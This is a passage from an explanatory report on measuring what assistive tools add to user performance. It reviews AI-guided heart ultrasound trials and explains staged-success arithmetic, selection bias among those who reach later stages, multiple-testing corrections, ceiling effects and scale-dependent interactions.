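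Most of the time saved came from two of the five views. The doctors who had practised with guidance found the long-axis view in a median of 23 seconds, compared with 56 for the other doctors, and the four-chamber view in 39 seconds, compared with 84. Times on the other three views did not differ significantly. Image quality was significantly better on the four-chamber view (a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 1) and the short-axis view (3, compared with 2). These scores are well below the top of the scale, so the scale had room to record better images, but the doctors still had a lot to learn.

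The groups may not have been equally skilled at the start. In the first test, the doctors assigned to guidance failed to find a view 18 times, and the other group four times. Two weeks later, the guidance group failed once and the other group eight times. A group that does unusually badly on one test will often do better on the next even without help, so some of the guidance group's improvement may have been chance. Five of the 38 doctors missed the final test.

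### A study where only experienced users improved

In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users*, Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026) report findings that seem to contradict these results. They tested 14 novices, most of them first-year residents in emergency medicine, and 10 second- and third-year residents. Everyone looked for the four-chamber view in three standardized patients, once with guidance and once without, in random order. Reviewers checked each recording against three yes/no criteria without knowing whether the guidance had been on.

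| | Novices, without guidance | Novices, with guidance | Experienced, without guidance | Experienced, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All essential structures visible | 59% | 57% | 67% | 87% |
| Correct imaging plane | 17% | 26% | 37% | 60% |
| Proper probe placement | 39% | 43% | 73% | 73% |
| Median time | 75 seconds | 136 seconds | 66 seconds | 98 seconds |

The experienced residents improved significantly only on the imaging plane. The novices didn't improve significantly on anything, and guidance made them significantly slower.

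The high scores in the two nurse studies don't conflict with this, because nobody knows what those nurses would have scored without guidance. The trauma-scan trial provides a better contrast because it compared beginners with and without help. So does a study of medical students by Karni and colleagues, which Lenning and colleagues cite. Students who used guidance during the final test recorded better four-chamber views than the controls but were slower.

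Several differences in design could explain the disagreement. The novices had 20 minutes of instruction, compared with a half-day and up to nine practice patients for the HeartFocus nurses. The novices attempted a single view, and the criterion for the imaging plane was strict enough that unguided novices met it in only 17% of recordings. In the nurse studies, a clip needed only a middling grade to pass. The novices also had to recognise a good image themselves, because an investigator saved the clip when they announced that the view was as good as it would get, whereas the nurses had software that could save a clip automatically.

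Lenning and colleagues suspect that their novices lacked the hand skills to benefit. An instruction to tilt the probe doesn't much help someone who can't tilt it without also sliding it across the skin. They also think 20 minutes of introduction may have been too short and recommend at least an hour. The trauma-scan trial fits this second explanation, since its beginners lost most of the extra time in the early rounds. Schneider and colleagues' results fit it less well, because students who had an extra two-hour practical session did no better than those who had only watched videos. But that study had only ten students in one group and nine in the other, so it could easily have missed a benefit.

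Chance explains the difference between the groups at least as well. On the imaging plane, guidance raised the pass rate by about 23 percentage points among experienced residents and about 10 among novices. A significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. By a rough test, chance alone would produce a gap this large almost 30% of the time. The experienced residents' improvement is also uncertain. The published figures imply that in nine pairs of recordings only the guided one passed, and in two pairs only the unguided one did. An exact test on these counts gives a probability of about 6.5%, above the usual 5% threshold.

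The study therefore gives a reason to test whether experienced users gain more than novices, but it doesn't show that they do. The "experienced" residents found the correct plane in only 37% of unguided attempts, so they are better described as partly trained. Such users may control the probe well enough to follow directions and still have plenty to gain, unlike sonographers, who have little room to improve. To test this, researchers could randomly assign beginners to different amounts of practice, then have each person scan with and without guidance. They would need many more participants than the 24 in this study, and a fair way to compare gains between groups that start at different levels.

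### What "expert-level" means for these scans

Nurses using HeartFocus matched experts at recording images adequate for four basic questions about the heart, but this does not show that they performed at expert level. The trial's criterion for success was a fixed rate of 80%, which the nurses could have met while doing noticeably worse than the experts. Adequate images can also differ in quality, since a clip rated 3 on the cardiologists' five-point scale counted as diagnostic, as did one rated 5.

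The choice of endpoint makes a large difference. If a scan had needed a diagnostic clip of all ten views to pass, at most 77.5% of the nurses' scans could have passed, because that was their success rate on the hardest view. If failures on different views were independent, about 35% of the nurses' scans and 92% of the experts' would have passed. The nurses' true figure is probably higher than 35%, since a patient who is hard to scan in one view is often hard to scan in others. Among the medical students, 44% of scans had all three views, compared with the 34% expected if failures were independent.

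Speed is also part of expertise. The HeartFocus nurses took an average of 23.6 minutes per scan. Trost and colleagues did not time the experts, but the expert in the medical student study found each view in 20 to 48 seconds on average, much less time than the students took. Slowness may not matter in a rural clinic where the alternative is no scan, but it matters more in an emergency department.

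Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, similarly notes that the 98.8% result for Caption Guidance measures whether experts considered the images adequate, not whether patients received a correct diagnosis or better care, and that it comes from a limited scan under study conditions. Huh and Park call expert-rated adequacy a surrogate endpoint, meaning a substitute for the outcome that matters to patients. The substitute is sensible for software that only helps people record images, because a cardiologist can't diagnose from a scan that doesn't show the heart. But the eight enlarged ventricles that cardiologists did not see on the nurses' scans were all on scans good enough to judge.

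## How a tool can help at several stages while the final result shows no difference

In many procedures, someone who fails one stage can't start the next, so a tool can help people get much further while barely changing the number who finish. A heart scan is different, because it may still be useful if a nurse records nine good views and misses the tenth.

### Multiplying the stages

In a procedure like this, final success is the product of the conditional success rates. With four stages:

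final success = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄

The formula doesn't assume that errors at different stages are independent, because each rate already describes only the people who got that far.

Suppose a tool helps people with the first three stages of an invented procedure but not with the last. The final column shows how many people each group would need for a trial to have a good chance of detecting the difference in cumulative success.

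| Stage | Pass, of those who reach it: without tool | With tool | Pass, of all who started: without tool | With tool | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 90% | 95% | 430 |
| 2 | 60% | 75% | 54% | 71% | 120 |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 27% | 43% | 140 |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 800 |

After stage three, 16 more people in every 100 have got through with the tool than without it. The last stage then stops three-quarters of the remaining people in each group, which shrinks the difference to about 4 in 100. In relative terms, the success rate is still 58% higher with the tool, as it was after stage three. But the number of people a trial needs depends heavily on the absolute difference.

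The final results can also be equal because the tool does harm at a later stage. If it raised the stage-two rate from 60% to 75% and lowered the stage-four rate from 25% to 20%, the two changes would cancel exactly (0.60 × 0.25 = 0.75 × 0.20), leaving no difference in the final result for even a very large trial to detect. This could happen if people relied on the tool to do the reasoning at stage two and reached stage four without understanding what they had done.

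### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference if a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a two-sided 5% test. Two-sided means that the test looks for harm as well as benefit, and 5% is the chance of a false alarm if the tool does nothing. When p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the tool, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

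n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. For final success, the calculation is:

n = 7.84 × (0.063 + 0.095) / 0.0394² ≈ 800

For passing stage two, it is:

n = 7.84 × (0.248 + 0.205) / 0.1725² ≈ 120

Chance variation is smaller at the endpoint because nearly everyone fails. But the difference between groups is less than a quarter as large, and the sample-size formula divides by the square of that difference, so testing at the endpoint takes almost seven times as many people.

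If researchers recruited 120 people per group, they could expect about 8 finishers without the tool and 13 with it. They would have only 19% power to detect that difference, so about four times out of five they would report no significant difference. Even if the results matched the true rates exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in final success would run from about 3 percentage points worse with the tool to 11 points better, so they couldn't rule out either slight harm or a large benefit. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance for drug trials, likewise explains that failing to reject the hypothesis of no effect doesn't make it true, and that the sample may have been too small.

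### Seeing the airway and passing the tube

Doctors often have to put a breathing tube into the windpipe of a critically ill patient. They use a lighted blade, the laryngoscope, to see the opening between the vocal cords, then pass the tube through it. A video laryngoscope has a camera on the blade, so it most directly helps doctors see the opening.

Lascarrou, Boisrame-Helms and colleagues (2017), in *Video Laryngoscopy vs Direct Laryngoscopy on Successful First-Pass Orotracheal Intubation*, randomly assigned 371 patients in French intensive care units to intubation with a video laryngoscope or an ordinary one. Doctors who didn't meet the trial's definition of an expert, mostly residents, made about 84% of the first attempts. First attempts succeeded in 67.7% of patients with video and 70.3% without. The main reason for failure with the ordinary laryngoscope was that the doctor couldn't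 see the opening of the windpipe, while with video it was that the doctor couldn't get the tube in. An observational study from 2026, *Association between video laryngoscope blade geometry and first-pass success during prehospital intubation*, describes the same pattern. Doctors nearly always had an adequate view, but almost a third of patients needed more than one attempt.

In a larger American trial, video improved first-attempt success as well as the view. *Video versus Direct Laryngoscopy for Tracheal Intubation of Critically Ill Adults* (Prekker, Driver and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,417 patients, and residents or fellows (doctors in further specialist training) performed over 90% of the procedures. Operators could see most of the vocal cords in 76.3% of patients with video and 44.7% without it. The first attempt succeeded in 85.1% of patients with video and 70.8% without it.

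The French trial's confidence interval excluded any gain above 7 percentage points, and the American trial's excluded any gain below 10, so low power doesn't explain the disagreement. The groups without video did almost equally well in the two trials, so the disagreement comes from the video groups. One possible cause is the equipment used in the second stage. The American hospitals routinely used a stylet or bougie, which help the doctor steer the tube, while the French protocol ruled out a stylet on the first attempt. Experience may also matter, since the American doctors had typically used video for about two-thirds of their earlier intubations. Neither trial randomly varied equipment or experience, so both explanations remain guesses, but a trial could test the first by randomly assigning patients to video with or without a stylet.

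Even the American gain didn't reach the next result down the line. Severe complications occurred in 21.4% of patients with video and 20.9% without.

Adrenaline for cardiac arrest is a more extreme case. *Improving vasopressor use in cardiac arrest* (Perkins and Couper, 2023) reviews an Australian trial in which paramedics restarted the heart before reaching hospital in 23.5% of patients given adrenaline and 8.4% of those given a placebo. The trial found no improvement in long-term survival, but it stopped after recruiting 601 of a planned 5,000 people. *A Randomized Trial of Epinephrine in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2018) reports a British trial of 8,014 people that did find an improvement, with 3.2% of the adrenaline group alive after 30 days compared with 2.4% of the placebo group. By the formula above, a trial needs about 90 people per group to detect the Australian difference in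 restarted hearts and about 5,400 per group to detect the British difference in survival.

### Why the people who reach a later stage are not comparable

Comparing pass rates at a later stage only among the people who reached it can be badly misleading, even in a randomized trial, although it avoids the multiplication.

Suppose each group has 200 users, half of them strong and half weak. With or without the tool, strong users always pass stage one and pass stage two 80% of the time. Weak users pass stage one 20% of the time without the tool and 80% with it. They pass stage two 20% of the time either way, so the tool doesn't affect anyone's ability at stage two.

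| | Without tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|
| Strong users who reach stage two | 100 | 100 |
| Weak users who reach stage two | 20 | 80 |
| Strong users who pass it | 80 | 80 |
| Weak users who pass it | 4 | 16 |
| Pass rate among those who reach stage two | 84 of 120 (70%) | 96 of 180 (53%) |
| Pass rate among everyone who started | 84 of 200 (42%) | 96 of 200 (48%) |

Among those who reach stage two, the pass rate is 17 percentage points lower with the tool. This is because the tool has brought 60 more weak users that far, and 12 of them pass. A researcher who looked only at this row might wrongly conclude that the tool harms people at stage two.

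Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but among people who reach stage two, those with the tool are less skilled on average than those without it. Statisticians call reaching stage two a collider because both the tool and the user's skill influence it. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* describes the same problem in medical trials that compare death rates among patients who are still alive.

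The size of the distortion depends on how much the same hidden trait matters at both stages. *A DAG-based comparison of interventional effect underestimation* gives a milder example, with 1,800 patients per group, half at low risk and half at high risk. The treatment halves the odds of a heart attack or similar event for everyone in both of two periods. Calculating from the paper's numbers, we find that high-risk patients make up 33% of the untreated patients still at risk in the second period and 38% of the treated ones. The odds ratio rises only slightly, from 0.54 in the first period to 0.58 in the second. It isn't exactly 0.50 in the first period because pooling patients with different risks changes the odds ratio. So a comparison among those who reach a stage isn't always far off, but you can't tell from the results alone whether it is.

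The British adrenaline trial shows how hard it is to interpret a comparison among survivors alone. Of the patients who lived to leave hospital, 31.0% of the adrenaline group (39 of 126) had severe brain damage or similar disability, compared with 17.8% of the placebo group (16 of 90). Adrenaline may harm the brain, but it may also have saved people whose brains had already gone too long without oxygen and who would otherwise have died. It is safer to count everyone who entered the trial. Each group had about 4,000 patients, and the adrenaline group had 36 more survivors, 23 more with severe impairment and 13 more without it. The difference of 13 could easily be chance.

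Researchers can avoid the problem by starting everyone at stage two, just as a flight simulator session can start at the landing. In the invented example, half of each group would then pass, which would show that the tool has no effect at stage two.

### Ways to analyse progress through the stages

When people must pass the stages in order, the simplest way to use the full record is a cumulative stage curve. This graph has one line for each group, showing what share of the people who started passed each stage. It requires only each person's group and the last stage they passed, and it keeps the benefit of random assignment because everyone who started stays in the denominator. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, which defends more complicated methods, treats the causal meaning of comparisons like this as beyond dispute.

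The curve can't show at which stage a difference arose. In the four-stage example, the gap between the lines narrows from 17 points after stage two to 16 after stage three, although the tool helps at stage three. It then narrows to 4 points after stage four, although the tool does no harm there. Counting people who leave early as failures is reasonable if they gave up, but it may bias the curve if, say, the unassisted group left because they were bored.

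The next two methods use odds, meaning the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. An odds ratio of 2 means that the tool doubles the odds. Here are the odds ratios in the four-stage example:

| Stage | Odds ratio for getting at least this far | Odds ratio for passing, among those who reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Ordinal regression, in its usual proportional-odds form, uses the middle column. Each person gets a score from 0 to 4 for the number of stages passed, and the model estimates a single odds ratio for getting further. Researchers can also include traits measured before the trial, such as training. The model assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every cut-off, which is nearly true here, since the values range from 1.7 to 2.1. If the common odds ratio is about 2, a trial needs roughly 105 people per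 group for 80% power, slightly fewer than for the stage-two comparison. Researchers also don't have to guess in advance which stage will show the largest difference. The 2025 laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) also used ordinal regression.

The method suits a tool that helps people throughout a procedure. If a tool helps early and hinders late, an average odds ratio can be close to 1 and hide both effects. Researchers can relax the assumption that effects are the same at every cut-off by using a partial proportional-odds model, which lets some of them differ, but the estimates become less certain. *Methodological approaches for analysing data from therapeutic efficacy studies* warns that estimation can also become difficult when nobody falls into one of the categories. In a hard procedure, the most important category, finishing,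 is likely to be the empty one.

A single odds ratio also treats progress through stage one the same as progress through stage four. The FDA raises a similar concern about composite endpoints, which combine several events into one result. If the events differ greatly in importance and the drug mainly affects the least important ones, the combined result doesn't accurately describe the benefit.

A continuation-ratio model works with the right-hand column. It contains one record for each stage a person attempted, and it estimates the odds of passing that stage among those who reached it:

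ln[qₖ / (1 − qₖ)] = αₖ + β × tool

Here qₖ is the conditional success rate at stage k, αₖ sets the difficulty of that stage, and "tool" is 1 for people who have the tool and 0 for the rest. The exponential of β is the tool's odds ratio. *Using ordinal outcomes to construct and select biomarker combinations for single-level prediction* notes that the model may be useful when people have to pass through one level to get to the next, as they do in a staged procedure. The basic model uses the same β at every stage, which would be wrong here because the true odds ratios fall from 2.1 to 1.0. Researchers would therefore want to estimate a separate β for each stage.

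Those separate estimates can show that the tool stops helping at stage four, but they still have the selection problem. For the strong and weak users, the model gives an odds ratio of 0.49 at stage two, as if the tool halved people's odds of passing. If the researchers had measured strength before the trial and included it in the model, the odds ratio would be the correct value of 1 within each type of user. This is a good reason to test skill at the start, although no test captures everything that helps people at both stages.

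### Estimating the effect on people who would reach the stage anyway

Principal stratification deals with selection more directly, by grouping people according to whether they would reach stage two with the tool and whether they would reach it without the tool. Some would reach it either way, some only with the tool, some only without it, and some never. The tool's effect on passing stage two has a clear meaning only for those who would reach it either way, because everyone else has no stage-two result in at least one case. Zehavi and Nevo (2021), in *Matching methods for truncation by death problems*, call the corresponding patients in medical trials "always-survivors".

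Researchers record each person's group, whether they reached stage two, and whether they passed it. They can't observe a person's type, because nobody can attempt stage one for the first time both with and without the tool. They usually assume monotonicity, which here means that the tool never stops anyone who would have reached stage two without it.

In the example with strong and weak users, 60% reach stage two unaided and 90% reach it with the tool. Under monotonicity, 60% of people would therefore get there either way and 30% only with the tool. The 120 unaided users who reach stage two are all people who would reach it either way, and 70% of them pass. The 180 aided users who reach it are a mixture of 120 such people and 60 who needed the tool, and 96 of the 180 pass. Researchers don't know how those 96 successes divide up:

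- If all 96 came from the 120 who would have got there anyway, their pass rate is 96/120, or 80%.
- If all 60 who needed the tool passed, only 36 successes remain for the other 120, and their pass rate is 30%.

The tool's effect on people who would reach stage two either way is therefore between a loss of 40 percentage points and a gain of 10. That range includes the true effect, zero, but also almost all the effects a researcher might want to rule out. More participants would not narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing which participants would reach stage two either way. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives bounds of this kind for patients who die before doctors can measure the outcome.

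Yang and Ding (2018), in *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption*, say that many such bounds are too wide to be useful and that monotonicity is often doubtful. It is doubtful for language models too, since one confident wrong answer could stop a user who would have managed alone. Researchers can narrow the bounds with further assumptions, such as that certain traits measured in advance predict who would get through, but they can't fully check these assumptions against the data.

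Statisticians disagree about whether the result is useful. In a panel discussion published as *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that nobody knows who belongs to such a group, in the trial or in the next population. Devan Mehrotra replied that his team had used the method for a planned main analysis in an HIV vaccine trial. For a vaccine, it makes sense to ask whether people who get infected anyway have less virus. The objection is stronger for a training tool, because an instructor can't identify the students who would reach stage two with or without help.

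### Testing several stages without inventing a success

Every extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. The FDA calculates that with ten independent endpoints and a useless drug, the chance of at least one false finding of benefit is about 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single endpoint. If false findings of harm count as well, the chance is about 40%. The risk rises more slowly for successive stages than for independent endpoints because the results overlap, since everyone who has passed stage three has also passed stage two. But a team that looks at the cumulative rate, the conditional rate and the time taken at each of four stages has made about a dozen comparisons.

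The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With four stages, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the tool has no effect) is at or below 1.25%. In the invented trial, this raises the number of people needed to detect the stage-two difference from 120 per group to 170. The Holm procedure is less strict. Researchers compare the smallest p-value with 1.25%, the next with 1.67% (5% divided by the three remaining tests), then 2.5% and 5%, and stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose the p-values are 0.6% for stage two, 1.4% for stage three, and above 10% for the others. Only stage two is significant under Bonferroni, but stage three is also significant under Holm.

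Researchers can also fix the order of the tests in advance, test each result at the full 5% level, and stop at the first one that isn't significant. If final success comes first and shows no difference, they can't claim an effect at any stage. If stage two comes first and shows an effect, they can claim it whatever the later results are. The FDA accepts a similar approach in drug trials, where it lets researchers make a more frequent or earlier event the primary endpoint when the most important event is too rare. Cancer researchers do this when they measure how long patients live without their disease getting worse and keep overall survival as a secondary endpoint.

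Researchers can't choose the stage after seeing the results. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA's draft guidance used the term "data-dredging" for attempts to extract a positive result from a failed trial. The FDA said such analyses may suggest hypotheses but don't give definitive results, because wanting a trial to succeed can influence which analyses people choose. A stage-two p-value of 0.005 is good evidence if stage two was the planned test, but if it is the best of 20 results that someone tried after the endpoint failed, it doesn't even meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025.

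In a French laryngoscope trial, Lascarrou and colleagues found no difference in first-attempt success, then ran an unplanned analysis in which severe complications were more common with video (9.5% compared with 2.8%, p = 0.01). Prekker and colleagues had planned to compare severe complications, and with almost four times as many patients they found practically no difference. The definitions and devices differed, so the French result may have been real in its own setting, but it was a poor basis for warning doctors elsewhere.

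### What an early gain is worth

A real gain at an early stage may still have no practical value. Perkins and Couper report that paramedics need to give adrenaline to about 4 patients to restart one extra heart, but to about 111 for one extra person to survive 30 days, and the effect on survival with good brain function is uncertain. Reporting the restarted hearts as the drug's benefit would be accurate but badly misleading, because families care about the later results.

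In the four-stage example, if nobody can pass the last stage, final success is 0% in both groups however much the tool helps in the earlier stages. If people could pass it 80% of the time, perhaps because a specialist took over or a later version of the tool covered it, final success would be 22% without the tool and 34% with it. The early gains are the same in both cases, but they raise final success only if users have a way past the last stage. A trial that doesn't give them one can't measure how much the early gains would be worth to users who have one.

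## How to detect ceilings and compare gains across skill levels

A trial can miss a tool's effect when nearly everyone passes, just as it can when successes are too rare to compare. This ceiling affects partly trained users more than beginners, who start further from the top of the scale. If a tool adds 20 percentage points to beginners' scores but only 5 to partly trained users' scores, it may help the second group less, or the test may have been too easy to show a larger gain.

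### How a measurement ceiling arises

Easy test items and capped scales can both cause a measurement ceiling. If all the patients in a heart-scan trial are slim and healthy, a nurse with one day's training may record a usable clip of the easiest view almost every time. A cardiologist who grades clips from 1 to 5 has to give both a very good clip and a perfect one a 5. In the trauma-scan trial, at least half of the guided beginners' clips got the top grade.

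A low pass mark or a long time limit can create a ceiling even when the task is hard to do well. Suppose nurses take an average of 100 seconds to find a view without guidance and 80 seconds with it, and times in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 seconds. With a 90-second limit, 31% of nurses pass without guidance and 69% pass with it. With a 150-second limit, 99.4% pass without guidance and 99.98% pass with it. The guidance saves 20 seconds on average in both cases, but the measured uplift falls from 38 percentage points to less than one. Recording each nurse's time instead of only pass or fail would avoid this problem.

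### Signs of a ceiling

The first thing to check is what share of people have the maximum score. Medical researchers often treat more than 15% as a ceiling effect. *A Thai version of the Michigan hand questionnaire (Thai MHQ)* uses this rule and explains that a questionnaire can't distinguish between patients with the top score or detect later improvement in them. But the threshold is only a convention. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (Wang and Li, 2025) found serious errors in simulations where only 10% of the scores on one test were at the maximum.

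*Ceiling Effects in Satisfaction-Based Survey Items* describes a much more severe case, a survey of trainee science teachers in Indonesia. All 22 items about their lectures, materials and practical classes exceeded the 15% threshold, and on average about half of respondents chose the top answer. The published averages and spreads imply that nearly everyone else chose the answer just below it, so in practice the scale had only two points.

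The 15% rule doesn't work for a stage graded pass or fail, because everyone who passes has the maximum score. Researchers can instead look at the unassisted pass rate, which limits how much uplift the stage can show. If 90% pass unaided, assistance can raise the pass rate by at most 10 percentage points.

Scores that bunch at the top also vary less. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* shows this by changing every simulated test score above 33 to 33. The cap lowered the mean, had less effect on the median, and badly distorted the variance. A tool that mainly helps the weakest users also brings scores closer together, so a smaller spread alone doesn't prove there is a ceiling. A spike at the maximum score makes a ceiling the more likely explanation.

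Expert scores are a more direct check. If sonographers score no higher than nurses with a day's training, the test isn't measuring the difference in their skill. The test is probably too easy if both groups score near the maximum. If both score well below it, the scoring may give credit for the wrong things, as the psychiatry checklist apparently did when medical students outscored practising physicians.

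Finally, researchers can calculate each item's difficulty, the share of unassisted people who pass it. If that share is above 90% for every item, the test can't distinguish good users from very good ones. The most useful items are ones that experts usually pass and unassisted users often fail. A small pilot with both groups can identify these items before the trial.

### When easy stages dilute an effect

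When partly trained users already pass most stages without help, an average over all stages understates a tool's effect on them and can distort a comparison with beginners. Suppose these users have a 97% pass rate on eight of ten stages, with or without a tool, and the tool raises their pass rate on the other two from 50% to 70%. Their average rises by only 4 points, from 87.6% to 91.6%.

If the same tool adds 20 points to beginners' pass rates at every stage, their average rises by 20 points. The tool also adds 20 points for partly trained users at both stages where they had much room to improve, but comparing the averages makes it seem to help beginners five times as much.

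Averaging over all ten stages also makes the effect somewhat harder to detect. If results at different stages are independent, a trial needs about 45 partly trained users per group to detect the change when it counts only the two hard stages, and about 68 when it counts all ten. The easy stages add little random variation because almost everyone passes them. The greater danger is that readers will take the 4-point average as the size of the tool's effect.

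Researchers can avoid this by reporting results for every stage and using pilot results to decide in advance which stages to combine. They should still score the easy stages, because a 97% pass rate leaves little room for improvement but makes harm easy to detect.

### One result on three scales

Even at a single stage, the answer to who gains more can depend on the scale. In this invented example, experts pass 97% of the time:

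| | Beginners | Partly trained users |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate without the tool | 40% | 90% |
| Pass rate with the tool | 60% | 95% |
| Gain in percentage points | 20 | 5 |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 2.11 |
| Gap share | 35% | 71% |

The odds of passing rise from 0.67 to 1.5 for beginners and from 9 to 19 for partly trained users. The gap share, the fraction of the distance to the expert score that the tool closes, is 20/57 for beginners and 5/7 for partly trained users. So beginners gain four times as much in percentage points, the odds slightly more than double for both groups, and partly trained users have twice the gap share.

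All three calculations are correct, but they suit different decisions. A clinic that wants to know how many more usable clips it will get from 100 scans needs the gain in percentage points. The remaining gap, which is 37 points for beginners and 2 for partly trained users, matters more to a clinic deciding whether nurses could replace its sonographers.

Results near the ceiling are also less certain. If the true expert rate is 99% instead of 97%, the gap share for partly trained users falls from 71% to 56%, while the beginners' gap share barely changes. Although the odds ratios are similar, a trial needs about 430 partly trained users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting their gain, but only about 95 beginners.

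### Why some interactions disappear

When a tool's effect differs between groups, statisticians say that the tool and the group interact. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) showed that some interactions depend entirely on the choice of scale. In its hypothetical memory experiment, people learn something under one of two conditions and answer questions 5 or 20 seconds later. The share of correct answers falls over time in both conditions, but further in the second. A researcher might conclude that people forget faster in the second condition.

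However, the researcher has measured the probability of a correct answer, not the quality of the memory behind it. Loftus drew four curves that could link the two, all of which show better memory producing more correct answers. With two of the curves, people lose more memory quality in the second condition than in the first. With the third they lose the same amount in both, and with the fourth they lose less in the second.

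Crossover interactions, in which the order of the results changes, don't have this problem. If a tool raised beginners from 40% to 60% and lowered partly trained users from 90% to 85%, it would help one group and harm the other on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. The interaction would also remain on any such scale if assisted beginners overtook assisted partly trained users. Neither happens in the three-scale example, so the difference in gains can disappear or reverse when the scale changes.

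*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) extends the argument. An experiment with two groups and two conditions has three effects: the difference between the groups, the average effect of the tool, and the interaction. The paper argues that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. In the three-scale example, the difference between groups averages 42.5 points, the tool's average effect is 12.5 points, and the interaction is the smallest at 7.5 points (by convention, half the difference between the two gains).

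Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, found that psychologists had largely overlooked Loftus's point. Of 66 interactions published in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, they classified only four as impossible to remove by changing the scale. They also gave 100 psychology students and academics an invented experiment with a removable interaction, and only four correctly identified it.

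They also warn about conditions that are too easy or too hard. Suppose a tool helps beginners but appears to do nothing for partly trained users, who score 98% without it. This interaction would appear on every scale if the effect on partly trained users were exactly zero, but a nonsignificant result near the ceiling is poor evidence that it is.

One remedy is to check whether the conclusion holds on several plausible scales. In the three-scale example, two standard scales give noticeably different results. The two gains are nearly equal when measured as odds ratios, but the beginners' gain is about 40% larger (0.51 compared with 0.36) on the probit scale, which converts each pass rate to a position on a bell curve.

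Wagenmakers and colleagues also suggest matching the groups' starting scores. Researchers could give partly trained nurses harder patients until they pass 40% of the time unaided, as beginners do. If the tool then raised the partly trained nurses to 55% and the beginners to 60%, the beginners would have gained more on any scale. But the groups would no longer be doing the same task, and the tool might work less well on harder patients.

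Researchers can still report that one group's pass rate rose by more percentage points than another's, and Wagenmakers and colleagues do not object to this. But a larger rise does not by itself show that the group's underlying skill improved more.

### What statistical models can recover

Censored regression, also called Tobit regression, estimates how people might have scored without a cap. It treats a maximum score as "at least this high" and assumes that the true scores follow a bell curve. For someone below the cap, the model uses the exact score. For someone at the cap, it uses only the probability that a true score is at or above the cap:

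P(true score ≥ cap) = 1 − Φ[(cap − μ) / σ]

Here μ is the average true score, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Fitting the model means finding the values of μ and σ that best match everyone's scores.

Wang and Li applied the Tobit model to data from 96 young adults who had repeatedly tried to recall a list of 12 words. One-third of them got every word right on one occasion, and 42% did on the next. The unadjusted average score rose by 0.18 words, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.094). The Tobit model gave an estimated gain of 0.38 words (p = 0.045).

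Ignoring a ceiling can also produce effects that don't exist. In one of Wang and Li's simulations, 100 people took two tests. Their true average stayed the same, but their true scores were 1.5 times as spread out on the second test. About 10% of scores on the first test and 20% on the second hit the cap (the second figure follows from their set-up). The cap lowered the second test's average more because it cut more from the high scores. Ordinary analysis gave a significant change in 18% of the simulated trials, when the rate should have been about 5%.

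The results were worse for interactions. In another simulation with 100 people and no true interaction, 10% of the scores on one predictor and about 25% of the outcomes were at the cap. Ordinary regression produced a falsely significant interaction about 70% of the time. With Tobit models, the rate was close to 5%.

These simulations are a favourable test of the Tobit models, because Wang and Li generated true scores that followed a bell curve, as the models assume. True scores in a real study may not, and researchers can't tell from the data how scores above the cap are distributed. The models can also fail to produce an answer, as one version did when Wang and Li tried to estimate an interaction in the word-recall data.

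A Tobit model also assumes that people at the maximum could have scored higher on a longer scale. Wang and Li distinguish this from a true performance limit, where the maximum is the person's real score. If a tool ceiling, the level at which assisted performance stops improving, were at the top of the scale, the model would estimate improvement that hadn't occurred.

Item response models use people's results on items of different difficulty. The simplest, the Rasch model, places people and items on the same scale:

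ln[p / (1 − p)] = ability − difficulty

The probability of passing is p, and a tool's effect is an addition to ability. Here is what happens when a tool raises someone's ability from 2.0 to 2.8:

| Item difficulty | Chance of passing without the tool | Chance of passing with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 98% | 99% |
| 0 (medium) | 88% | 94% |
| 2 (hard) | 50% | 69% |

The same improvement barely shows on the easy item but is obvious on the hard one. Adding 0.8 to ability would also raise beginners in the three-scale example from 40% to about 60%, and partly trained users from 90% to about 95%. Under this model, the tool helps both groups about equally.

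The Rasch model assumes that one ability matters for every item and that the tool makes all the items easier by the same amount. The second assumption is often doubtful. Software that directs a probe but gives no advice on positioning the patient helps with some items and not others, and a single estimate of its effect would hide the difference. Researchers can estimate a separate effect for each item, but they will again learn little from the easy items.

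Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, used a related model to examine a dispute over a failed replication. In 2008, Schnall reported that people who had seen words related to cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. The replication found no difference. Schnall attributed this to a ceiling effect, because more participants had given the most extreme ratings.

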